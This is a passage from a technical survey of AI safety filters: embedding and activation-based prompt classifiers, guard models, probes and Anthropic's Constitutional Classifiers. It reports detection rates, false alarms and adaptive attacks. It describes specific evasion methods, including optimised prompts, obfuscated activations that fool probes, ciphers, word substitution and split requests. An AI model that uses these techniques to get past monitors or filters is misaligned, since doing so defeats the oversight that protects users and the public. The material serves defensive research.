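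| MMA | Symbol-based | 1.12% | 17.70% | 30.34% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Symbol-based | 0.01% | 0.82% | 25.93% |
| P4D | Symbol-based | 0.46% | 11.01% | 70.18% |

SafeGuider let through at most 1.12% of the symbol-based attacks and at most 5.48% of the word substitutions. On violence, hatred and other themes, it let through at most 1.40% of either type. The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but for filters it counts every prompt that passes, even if the generator would not have drawn anything forbidden.

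The more readable attacks were harder to catch, as with perplexity filters, but the difference is much smaller here. The division between more and less readable attacks is rough, because SneakyPrompt often uses invented words and the gibberish detector flagged half of the I2P prompts.

SafeGuider wrongly flagged 0.70% of the captions from its training source and 0.15% of captions from COCO. When it flags a prompt, it can search for words to remove until the embedding scores as safe but still resembles the original, and then generate a picture from the remaining words. A false alarm can therefore give the user a somewhat less accurate picture after a longer wait, rather than a refusal.

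### Does the classifier respond to harm or to style?

All of SafeGuider's harmless training examples were captions. A network trained to separate captions from attacks could partly learn to flag anything that does not read like a caption, and so work as a check for distance from ordinary prompts. SafeGuider's measurements do not rule this out. On a scale where 0 means two sets of embeddings have the same distribution, the word substitutions scored 0.496 against captions and the symbol-based attacks scored 0.993. The meaningless symbol-based prompts were therefore further from captions than the readable word substitutions, although both asked for forbidden pictures.

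The I2P results fit either explanation. SafeGuider flagged about 95% of the sexual I2P prompts, but without a filter only 60% of them led to a detected sexual image from Stable Diffusion 2.1, even with three images generated per prompt. The classifier may have recognised a harmful intention that the generator failed to carry out, or reacted to the way these users write. A test on harmless prompts written as lists of fragments would help settle the question, but the paper's only harmless prompts are captions.

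Wang and colleagues raise the same doubt. They argue that CLIP's final embedding mixes harmful content with everything else in the prompt, so their filter, AEIOU, uses earlier signals from CLIP's attention heads. These are small components within its layers that each combine information from the prompt in a different way. For each head, AEIOU finds the direction that best separates harmful from harmless examples. It then measures how far a new prompt lies along each direction and averages the results. The method resembles the checks on activations in language models.

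With CLIP, AEIOU caught 98% of harmful prompts and flagged 0.9% of harmless captions. Ten training prompts, five harmful and five harmless, were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. This may be because the attention heads represent harm very clearly, or because the test was easy, since every harmless prompt was a caption from one collection and contained no sensitive words.

The two papers appear to disagree about whether the final embedding separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Wang and colleagues' plot, the two groups overlapped considerably, while SafeGuider found distinct clusters. The papers used different prompts, which could account for some of this. Groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may also be easy to separate using all 768 dimensions. SafeGuider's low error rates show that the final embedding contained enough information to separate harmful from harmless prompts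 in its test sets.

### Attackers who know the filter

SafeGuider's developers tested an attacker with full knowledge of the generator and the filter. They started with the P4D prompts for sexual content and extended MMA, an existing search method, so that it pursued two aims at once:

total loss = (1 − δ) × loss for the forbidden picture + δ × loss for passing SafeGuider

The weight δ works like the weight α in the 2023 test of perplexity filters. At δ = 0, the search did not take SafeGuider into account, and 0.46% of attempts succeeded. At δ = 1, the search optimized only for passing the filter, and 7.34% of prompts passed, but only 13% of those still produced a forbidden picture. The attack's highest success rate was 1.84%, at δ = 0.5. The percentages fit a test set of about 218 prompts, which would mean one success at δ = 0 and four at δ = 0.5.

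The researchers explain that the two aims conflict because removing the harm from the embedding also tends to remove it from the picture. This is a better reason for optimism than perplexity filters offered, but the conflict is incomplete because the generator uses the embeddings of all the tokens, while SafeGuider checks only the last one. When the researchers replaced the last embedding with one from a harmless prompt, the result passed the filter. They argue that no real prompt would produce that combination, so a user could not exploit it by typing. Their argument does not settle whether a real prompt could come close enough.

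Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on AEIOU with a more successful attacker. Their search also extended MMA, but once a prompt could pass the filter by a small margin, the search concentrated on producing the intended picture. According to an automatic image classifier, it succeeded for 31 of 100 target prompts, compared with 79 when the only defence was a check for sensitive words. Human judges counted 28 and 75 successes, respectively.

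The gap between 1.84% and 31% does not show that SafeGuider is the stronger filter, because the tests used different starting prompts and different kinds of search. Boreiko and colleagues found that attacks on perplexity filters worked much better when the search treated passing the filter as a fixed requirement instead of mixing it into the loss. The attack on AEIOU came close to using a fixed requirement, while the attack on SafeGuider mixed passing the filter into the loss. SafeGuider's figure might rise considerably if the search used a fixed requirement.

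AEIOU's developers added 25 of the successful attacks to its training data and gave them extra weight, which cut the attack's success rate from 31% to 7%. The rate fell to zero when they combined either version of the filter with a generator altered to avoid sexual content. In their test of an attacker who could only submit prompts and observe the results, none of 100 attempts using SneakyPrompt succeeded against AEIOU.

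Neither paper tested an adaptive attacker who had to keep the text fluent, or one who used a language model to write and revise natural descriptions. These attackers matter because they would not start from the strange prompts that lie furthest from captions. Requiring fluency might make an embedding filter harder to attack, or it might help the attacker if these classifiers partly respond to style. SafeGuider's adaptive test also covered only sexual content, although the filter is meant to catch seven kinds of harm.

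### Current generators

Most of this evidence comes from versions of Stable Diffusion that use CLIP's text encoder, which has 63 million parameters. Many current generators use a full language model instead. The end-of-sequence position may play a different role in those models, and attacks tuned to CLIP may not work on them.

Two prompt filters worked well with T5, the larger encoder that FLUX.1, released in 2024, combines with CLIP. After SafeGuider retrained its classifier for T5, 6.4% of sexual I2P prompts and 0.4% of Ring-A-Bell prompts passed, close to the results with CLIP. AEIOU's AUROC was 0.998 with T5 and 0.999 with CLIP. These were fixed tests with the same kinds of captions and attacks.

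*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), from a team at Alibaba, tested five newer open generators, including Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-klein. Four of the five use versions of the language model Qwen, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, as their text encoder. InGuard's prompt classifier averages the embeddings of all the tokens and passes the result to a small network, which grades sexual content and gore from 0 to 5 and identifies five protected cartoon characters.

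The researchers compared this inner classifier with two outer ones, mE5 and mBERT, which are language models that process the prompt independently of the generator. The table gives the share of prompts that each classifier labelled correctly and the share of harmless prompts it flagged.

| Prompt classifier | Sexual content | Gore | Characters | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer, mBERT | 89.2% | 92.6% | 96.1% | 13.1% |
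| Outer, mE5 | 90.7% | 93.7% | 97.2% | 8.0% |
| Inner, across five generators | 93.0–93.8% | 95.2–95.8% | 98.2–98.8% | 3.8–6.6% |

The inner classifier did better on every measure for every generator, though its accuracy was only a few percentage points higher than mE5's. It added 6 to 16 million parameters, compared with 282 million for mE5, because the generator's encoder had already processed the prompt. Ball and colleagues' theorem concerns filters with much less computing power than the model they protect. This kind of filter narrows that gap with very little added computation, since it starts from the generator's own representation of the request.

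However, the classifiers outside the generator were small. The paper acknowledges that a larger one could be more accurate but would need more compute, and it does not test one. The results support using the generator's encoder when speed matters, but they do not show that a filter inside the generator would be more accurate than a large guard model outside it.

The test prompts were also more demanding than captions. A model that can interpret pictures wrote most of them from real images, in English and Chinese. The harmless ones included difficult cases, such as a robot animal that only resembles a protected character, so the false positive rates are more informative than those for SafeGuider and AEIOU. But the prompts are still machine-written descriptions, and the training prompts came from the same process with different source images, so results could differ for lists of fragments typed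 by real users.

InGuard also includes a component that alters the embeddings of risky prompts to make the picture safe, and a detector that checks the picture while it is being generated. The researchers compared this complete inner system with an outer system that combined mE5 with a checker for finished pictures. Their safety rate is the share of all requests that ended with a safe picture or a refusal. Benign disturbance is the share of harmless requests that the system blocked or answered with a picture whose meaning it had changed. They counted a request as harmless only if the prompt and the unfiltered picture were both safe.

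| Generator | Safety rate, no filter | Safety rate, outer | Safety rate, inner | Disturbance, outer | Disturbance, inner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 56.7% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

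The two systems were about equally safe, but the inner one disturbed 58% to 74% fewer harmless requests. On Z-Image-Turbo, it would disturb 26 of every thousand harmless requests instead of 99.

The prompt classifier accounts for only part of the inner system's advantage. The inner system refuses fewer borderline prompts because it can alter them instead, and the researchers tuned its blocking thresholds separately for each generator. The outer system could only block, and it used the same text thresholds for every generator. *InGuard* states that the comparison does not separate the effects of the individual components.

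The paper also shows that older attacks carry over unevenly. The researchers sent established sets of prompts for sexual content to the five generators, with no filter in place, and counted how often they produced a forbidden picture. Ring-A-Bell prompts, optimized against early versions of Stable Diffusion, still worked 45% to 60% of the time. MMA prompts, also tuned to older models, worked 1% to 26% of the time, and I2P prompts 3% to 16%. The new benchmark's prompts, made without adversarial search, worked 31% to 77% of the time and beat Ring-A-Bell on four of the five generators.

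A high detection rate on an old attack set can therefore mean little for a new generator. SafeGuider stopped almost 99% of MMA prompts, but only about 1% of those prompts produced a forbidden picture on FLUX.2-klein in the first place. Ring-A-Bell remains a relevant threat, and both GuardT2I and SafeGuider caught it most reliably of all the attacks.

For current generators, plain descriptions of forbidden scenes may be a larger everyday problem than strange optimized text, and InGuard handled such descriptions well. Its evaluation did not include prompts rewritten to evade it, and the paper lists resistance to such rewriting as an important next step. The adaptive attacks on SafeGuider and AEIOU both targeted Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model.

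## Language-model experiments with input filters that read meaning

"How do I break into my own car?" and "How do I break into my neighbour's car?" are equally ordinary English, so perplexity gives a filter no basis for treating them differently. A meaning-based filter has to distinguish them by whose car it is. Filters for language models get that information from a separate guard model, a general-purpose embedding of the prompt, or the protected model's own activations.

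### Guard models, embedding classifiers and probes

A guard model is itself a language model. Meta built the first Llama Guard by fine-tuning its seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 to label unsafe text by category of harm. WildGuard works similarly, while GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before classifying the text. A provider can also ask a general-purpose model, without further training, whether a prompt is malicious, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge.

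Because a guard model processes the whole prompt, it can in principle detect a harmful request inside a role-play even when every word is probable. But a second model then has to run on every prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that a guard as capable as the main model could double the running cost. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one guard for prompts and another for responses, which together added 23.7% to the computation.

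An embedding classifier usually needs less computation. A small encoder produces the prompt's embedding, and a conventional classifier labels it harmful or harmless. Paraphrases tend to have similar embeddings, so the classifier may recognise a familiar request in new words, which a perplexity filter cannot do. The *SoK* survey by Wang and colleagues lists a filter of this type that uses a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, but does not test it. There is less evidence on this design for language models than for image generators. The most similar filters in published comparisons are small text classifiers such as Meta's Prompt Guard, whose developers retrained the encoder for the task.

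A probe is a small classifier that uses the protected model's own activations. The simplest kind is linear:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer for one token, often the last token of the prompt. The weights w and the constant b are learned from labelled examples, and the probe flags a prompt whose score exceeds a threshold. The probe can use the main model's interpretation of the prompt, which may include a disguised request that a weaker guard could not decode. It adds very little computation because the main model has already computed h. Kramár and colleagues put the added computation at less than a ten-thousandth of what a language-model classifier requires.

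A provider has to train a new probe for each model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that applies one fixed policy to one target model, and leaves open whether its results transfer to other deployed systems.

### Perplexity and activations on the same prompts

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, compared their own activation-based filter with a perplexity filter and several others. SALLIE compares each new prompt with stored examples:

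1. It runs the prompt through an open model once, without generating a response, and records the last token's activations at a range of layers.
2. At each layer, it finds the k stored prompts with the most similar activations and calculates what share of them are malicious.
3. It averages these shares across the layers and flags the prompt if the average reaches a threshold.

Suppose k is 5 and the nearest neighbours at four layers include 5, 4, 3 and 4 malicious prompts. The malicious shares are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.8. This is above 0.65, the threshold the researchers used for text with Microsoft's Phi-3.5, so SALLIE would flag the prompt.

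The stored examples included about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs, some of them images. For most filters, the researchers used a separate validation set to choose the threshold that missed the fewest attacks while flagging at most 0.1% of harmless inputs. They tested the filters on another separate set of about 1,000 harmless and 1,550 malicious inputs. The text attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an application passes to the model, and jailbreaks from a public collection called StrongREJECT. The table gives results for text.

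| Filter | What it uses | Jailbreaks missed | Injections missed | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Wording | 99% | 67% | 33% |
| EEG-Defender | Activations | 82% | 62% | 77% |
| PIShield | Activations | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| HiddenDetect | Activations | 17% | 70% | 2% |
| RCS-KCD on Phi-3.5 | Activations | 17% | 0% | 32% |
| SALLIE on Gemma 3 | Activations | 20% | 25% | 6% |
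| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | Activations | 39% | 32% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | General-purpose judge | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | General-purpose judge | 7% | 1% | 0% |

The perplexity filter's F1 score on text was 0.31, ranking twelfth of 13 configurations. It did worse than guessing against jailbreaks, since flagging a third of all prompts at random would have caught a third of the jailbreaks.

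Thresholds can also transfer very badly from validation to test data. The perplexity filter's threshold had flagged at most 0.1% of harmless text in validation, but it flagged 33% in the test. PIShield, which uses activations, flagged every harmless text. The researchers meant to compare these filters at a common false positive rate, but the rates differed so much that the miss rates alone are of little use for comparing them. SALLIE on Phi-3.5 stayed fairly close to the intended false positive rate, though it missed more than a third of the jailbreaks.

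The two general-purpose judges did best on text, without being tuned for the task. The test contained too few harmless prompts to show that they wrongly flag fewer than a few in a thousand. The judges also have to generate an answer for every prompt they check. SALLIE generates nothing, but it took 217 to 712 milliseconds to process a 1,000-token text, depending on the model.

### Guard models against nine types of attack

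Wang and colleagues tested 13 filter configurations with Llama 3 8B against nine types of attack, from handwritten jailbreaks to conversations that build up over several turns. The table gives averages for eight of the filters that inspect the prompt or how the model processes it.

| Filter | Attacks that passed the filter | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 95.8% | 23.9% |
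| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| GradSafe | 64.0% | 22.4% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| SelfDefend, direct version | 42.5% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| Gradient Cuff | 26.9% | 14.8% |

The perplexity filter let through more attacks than any of the other 12 configurations. It stopped 38% of the GCG prompts and none of the other eight types. In the 2023 tests, similar filters caught nearly all GCG prompts. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity among a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so a single oddly worded request could have made it too lenient.

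Llama Guard blocked about 30% of attacks, but the success rate fell by only one percentage point, mostly because Llama 3 would have refused the blocked prompts anyway. GuardReasoner was more effective against eight of the nine attacks, reducing their average success rate from 15% to just under 4%. It didn't help against the ninth, X-Teaming, in which a language model plans and revises a conversation. X-Teaming succeeded 91% of the time without a filter and 92% with GuardReasoner.

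GuardReasoner also used the most memory and caused some of the longest delays. The perplexity filter and Llama Guard added almost no delay and used about the same amount of memory, since both ran on Llama 2 7B. A perplexity filter therefore doesn't always need less memory or time than a guard model. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tested six filters on AI systems that act in a physical or simulated environment, found a similar trade-off between security, usability and efficiency.

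Guard models also differ in what they recognise. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared two of them with a judge and a linear probe, both based on Llama 3.1 8B, on prompts from 18 datasets. The table gives detection rates, with the probe at its stricter threshold.

| Prompts | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 37% | 97% | 86% | 65% |
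| Jailbreaks | 49% | 29% | 60% | 60% |
| Injections in outside material | 37% | 27% | 7% | 53% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard recognised almost every dangerous request in plain words but fewer than a third of the jailbreaks. Its training on ordinary conversations seems to have taught it to recognise dangerous subjects better than attempts to disguise them. Prompt Guard 2, which Meta built to detect attempts to manipulate a model, caught a larger share of the jailbreaks than of the plain requests and raised very few false alarms.

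A judge's results depend heavily on how the provider words the question. In a separate test with four wordings, the same judge caught between 11% and 93% of injections in outside material. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.4% for the one that caught 11%.

### Harmless prompts about dangerous subjects

OR-Bench is a collection of harmless prompts that sound toxic. The direct version of SelfDefend, which asks a second language model whether a request is harmful, flagged 22.1% of 1,000 such prompts. Wang and colleagues give the other filters' results on a relative scale, which implies false positive rates of at least 12% for WildGuard, 10% for GuardReasoner and 5% for Llama Guard. The perplexity filter had the lowest rate, because a dangerous word in a well-formed sentence is not improbable.

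Computer security is an especially hard subject for filters because people who defend systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. Kramár and colleagues tested filters for hacking requests on separate sets of harmless and harmful prompts. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, with two probes. The simple probe averages its score over all tokens, while the improved one looks for the worst short stretch.

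| Test prompts | Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Averaging probe | Improved probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Flagged | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | Flagged | 14% | 11% | 7% |
| Very long harmless prompts | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Missed | 6% | 99% | 3% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 14% | 63% | 26% |
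| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 9% | 70% | 2% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives | Missed | 21% | 48% | 42% |

All three flagged harmless security questions far more often than ordinary coding requests. Because real attacks are rare, the researchers chose thresholds that gave a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times the weight of a missed attack. They gave a false alarm on a security question less than half the weight of a missed attack, a choice that would mostly hurt security professionals and students.

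Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable judge, improved on Flash in only some respects. It flagged 7% of the harmless security questions, half as many as Flash, but missed 16% of the short attacks and 34% of the narratives.

### Unfamiliar languages and framings

Guard models tend to let through text in unfamiliar languages, which perplexity filters tend to flag. When Wang and colleagues tested 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, Llama Guard missed 95% of them, WildGuard 80%, GuardReasoner 35%, and Prompt Guard all of them. The misses mattered little in this test because Llama 3 complied with only 4% of the prompts even with no filter. They would matter more for a model that understood Bengali well but refused less reliably.

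New framings cause similar problems in English. One attack in the survey splits a harmful request into less suspicious parts within a single prompt. Llama Guard missed 84% of these prompts and GuardReasoner missed 36%. GuardReasoner may have done better because it writes out its reasoning, which gives it a chance to put the parts together. The narratives in Kramár and colleagues' test were also harder to detect than the same requests in plain words, and the improved probe missed them twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

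### From training data to live traffic

The averaging probe missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts because the many harmless tokens outweighed the few harmful ones. Whole-prompt perplexity misses a short strange stretch for the same reason. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and ten harmful ones in a row score 5 each while the other 990 score −1. The average is −0.94, so the prompt looks harmless. The improved probe calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which in this example is 5.

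Taking a maximum can instead cause false alarms, because a long prompt has more tokens that could trigger one. One probe that used the highest single-token scores flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The researchers could also train a probe directly on long prompts, but this was 22 times as expensive.

Differences in style are harder to correct. Fomin trained a probe on all but one of the benchmark's datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. In these leave-one-out tests, the probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. It flagged 0.4% of the harmless instructions in one collection and 17% of the ordinary business emails in another.

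A second classifier, trained on the same activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from, was right 89% of the time. A probe can therefore score well by learning that prompts formatted like one dataset are malicious and prompts formatted like another are harmless. Image filters trained on captions raise the same doubt. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, but none closed the gap. Prompts from the same dataset also had more similar text embeddings than prompts from different datasets, so an embedding classifier could learn the same shortcut.

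*False Sense of Security* (2025) found an even larger drop. Its probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar kinds of data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar kinds. In the worst case, a probe got almost every prompt wrong.

Despite these results, meaning-based filters can raise few false alarms in real use. Anthropic's two guards increased the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from its Claude.ai service, or about 19 conversations. A provider can choose the threshold using its own traffic, which researchers with public datasets cannot do. Attacks are harder to sample in advance, so the miss rate is less certain than the false positive rate.

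### Attackers who know the filter

Nasr and colleagues got past three of four input classifiers with more than 90% of their adaptive attacks, and past the fourth with 71%. Those attacks were prompt injections, so the exact rates may not apply to jailbreaks. The researchers still consider such classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers, partly because the classifiers are easy to deploy.

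Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that probes usually caught at least 90% of ordinary jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. However, adapted attacks could often reduce detection from 100% to zero and still obtain forbidden output 90% of the time. The strongest attackers had access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service do not have. Attackers limited to typed text were less successful, though they weakened every probe.

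Defenders can retrain the filter on the attacks that beat it. Bailey and colleagues tried this for more than 70 rounds, and new attacks still got through. But they also found that on a harder task, writing database queries, hiding the model's internal activity from a probe made its code worse. If the same holds for dangerous technical work, an attacker who evades the probe may get less useful help.

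Kramár and colleagues combined two filters, using a probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the uncertain 8%. The pair had a lower overall error than either filter alone at about a fiftieth of Gemini's cost, although the margins of error were wide. The arrangement resembles the entropy gate in front of Llama Guard, but a probe is meant to measure harm, so it should forward more of the fluent harmful requests. The researchers concede, however, that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

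The strongest later result comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which combined probes with a guard model that reads the prompt and the response together. The system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, no single jailbreak drew answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. Because the system also reads the response, its success can't be credited to reading the prompt alone.

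A prompt filter that reads meaning, used on its own, mostly gives attackers a different model to exploit. Passing a perplexity filter requires wording to which the scoring model assigns high probability, while passing a guard model requires a prompt that the guard labels harmless and the main model still answers. The second is often harder, because hiding a request from the guard may also hide it from the main model. However, the Bengali prompts show how differently two models can treat the same text. A probe avoids that mismatch by using the main model's own activations. It is still a separate classifier that makes mistakes, and Bailey and colleagues showed that a model can produce the same forbidden output from activations that the probe scores as harmless.

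## Experiments and red-teaming with output-side classifiers

An attacker can word a prompt in many ways, but an attack succeeds only if the model produces forbidden text or a forbidden picture. An output-side classifier inspects that output. If a garbled prompt, a role-play and a plain question all lead to the same response, the classifier judges the same text each time, so a more fluent prompt gives the attacker no direct advantage. The classifier also doesn't have to predict how the model will react to a suspicious prompt. If the model refuses, the response is harmless and the classifier can let it through.

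A classifier can still miss harm in the response. The model may write in a code that the user knows how to reverse, as Glukhov and colleagues pointed out, or it may supply one harmless-looking piece of a larger project. Chatbots also display text while they are still generating it, so if the classifier detects the harm only halfway through, the user already has the first half. A provider could hold back each response until it was complete, but every user would then wait longer.

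### Llama Guard on responses

*Logit-Gap Steering* tested whether the style of a prompt affects how well an output filter works. The researchers attacked 13 open models with three kinds of suffix: random characters, garbled strings from a GCG search, and fluent phrases found by their own method. Each attack could try eight suffixes per request and counted as a success if any of them worked. They then repeated the test with a perplexity filter on the prompt, with Llama Guard 3 on the response, and with both.

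| Suffixes | No filter | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard 3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% | At most 6.1% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% | At most 1.0% |
| Fluent phrases | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% | 16.6–17.5% |

The perplexity filter nearly eliminated the GCG attack but hardly affected the other two. Llama Guard 3 greatly weakened all three. Its block rate was between 52% and 56% for every kind of suffix, which suggests that it responded to the model's output rather than the wording of the prompt.

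That block rate probably covers all responses, including refusals and failed attempts, so it can't tell us much about how many successful jailbreaks the filter missed. If the filter had missed almost half of the harmful responses, an attacker with several working suffixes for a request would usually have gotten at least one harmful response past it. Llama Guard 3 instead prevented between 77% and 89% of the successes.

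The filter performed worse in some cases than the averages suggest. On Qwen2.5-72B, a large model that was hard to jailbreak, the fluent suffixes succeeded 37.9% of the time without a filter and 30.4% with Llama Guard 3, so the filter stopped only about a fifth of the successes. Even with the filter, the fluent suffixes succeeded more often overall than the other two attacks. The paper attributes this to the eight fluent suffixes tending to fail on different requests, which made it more likely that at least one would work.

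The accuracy of an output classifier also depends on whose definition of harm the test uses. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) compared guard models on seven collections of labelled responses. One model, WildGuard, averaged an F1 score of 0.77, but its scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.93 across the collections. Some of that spread may come from harder examples, and some from disagreement about what a filter should block.

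### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic avoided much of that disagreement by choosing a narrow target. Its Constitutional Classifiers guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while other safeguards cover other kinds of harm. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, who developed the 2025 version, began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not write about. For example, the rules permit explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

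The researchers turned the rules into classifiers as follows:

1. A language model without safety training writes prompts and responses for every permitted and forbidden category.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model invents further attacks.
3. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary, harmless material.
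4. They train one language model to classify prompts and another to classify responses.

Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because the classifier learns the limits of harmless chemistry from them. Latent Guard's training on matching safe prompts served the same purpose for image generators.

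The prompt classifier also blocks prompts meant to set up a code between the user and the model, because the response classifier could not interpret the coded output. The output check in this design therefore depends partly on the prompt check.

The response classifier produces a new score after every token. For a response of T tokens, with a label y of 1 if the whole response is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, the researchers minimise

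loss = λ × loss for predicting the next token + Σ BCE(y, pₜ)

where pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, that the complete response will be harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log pₜ for a harmful response and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so it grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model.

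In use, the system stops the response as soon as one score exceeds the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the first four scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4. The response ends at the third token, so the lower fourth score has no effect. To match this rule, the researchers gradually replace the score pₜ with the highest score so far during training.

Scoring every token limits how much harmful text reaches the user, but only if the rest of the software works properly. In one test, an error allowed participants to receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. A report that relied on the extra tokens looked like a complete success until Anthropic found the error.

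### The first bounty and the public demo

Anthropic tested the system by paying people to break it with a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. It chose this goal because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers would need reliable help with most of them.

The first bounty programme ran for two months and offered up to $15,000 per report. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400) trying to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer earned credit if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports earned credit for all ten questions, though nine earned it for more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no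 report earned credit for more than five.

This prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which is far too much for ordinary use. A filter that blocks that much will also stop many attacks, so the result did not show that a usable version would resist them. It was still informative, because the participants knew how the system worked and could study its refusals.

The researchers reran a random tenth of the participants' prompts to find out which parts of the system had helped. Against a model with no safety training, 16% of the prompts succeeded. That figure is low mainly because many participants had altered the questions so much that the answers no longer contained the forbidden details. Safety training reduced it to 14%, adding the prompt classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the response classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The largest drop came with the prompt classifier, but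 because it was added before the response classifier, that drop includes attacks that either classifier would have stopped.

An improved version of the classifiers, aimed only at chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The attacks included some designed to evade classifiers, but nobody adjusted them in response to this system's refusals.

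The narrow subject also helped keep the refusal rate low. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader rules used in the bounty, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. Even the chemistry version raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, so students and chemists would be refused more often than the average suggests.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system designed to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's report on the demo, 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

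Some of the successful methods had the model write in a cipher or replace the names of dangerous substances with harmless words. Both exploit the weakness that theory predicts for filters that check only the output.

Anthropic notes that the demo was easier to beat than a real service in some ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although a provider could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and patch the gaps those users found.

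### Prompt and response together

Before building the successor, Cunningham and colleagues attacked the older design further and found two recurring weaknesses. Attackers could get past the prompt classifier by scattering fragments of a request through harmless material and having the model put them together. They could also get past the response classifier by having the model disguise its answer.

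Their solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the prompt. Suppose a user tells a model to call every bird a "teapot" and then asks what teapots eat in winter. An answer that recommends sunflower seeds for teapots makes sense only when read with the prompt. A request split into pieces is also easier to recognise once the model starts to put them back together in the response.

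Disguises also hurt the attacker by making the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of these attacks on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in plain language, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's advantage over chance. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

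The exchange classifier alone required 50% more computation than the two separate classifiers. To reduce this, the researchers first added a smaller classifier that checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The smaller classifier's false alarms therefore use some extra computation but don't cause refusals.

The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a linear probe on Claude's own activations. Like the probes described earlier, this probe adds almost no computation.

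Training a probe to score unfinished responses raises a problem that the 2025 loss formula handled poorly. A harmful response may begin with the same innocent introduction as a harmless one. If every token counts equally, training pushes the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout that introduction. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, giving zₜ, and weight each position by

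wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

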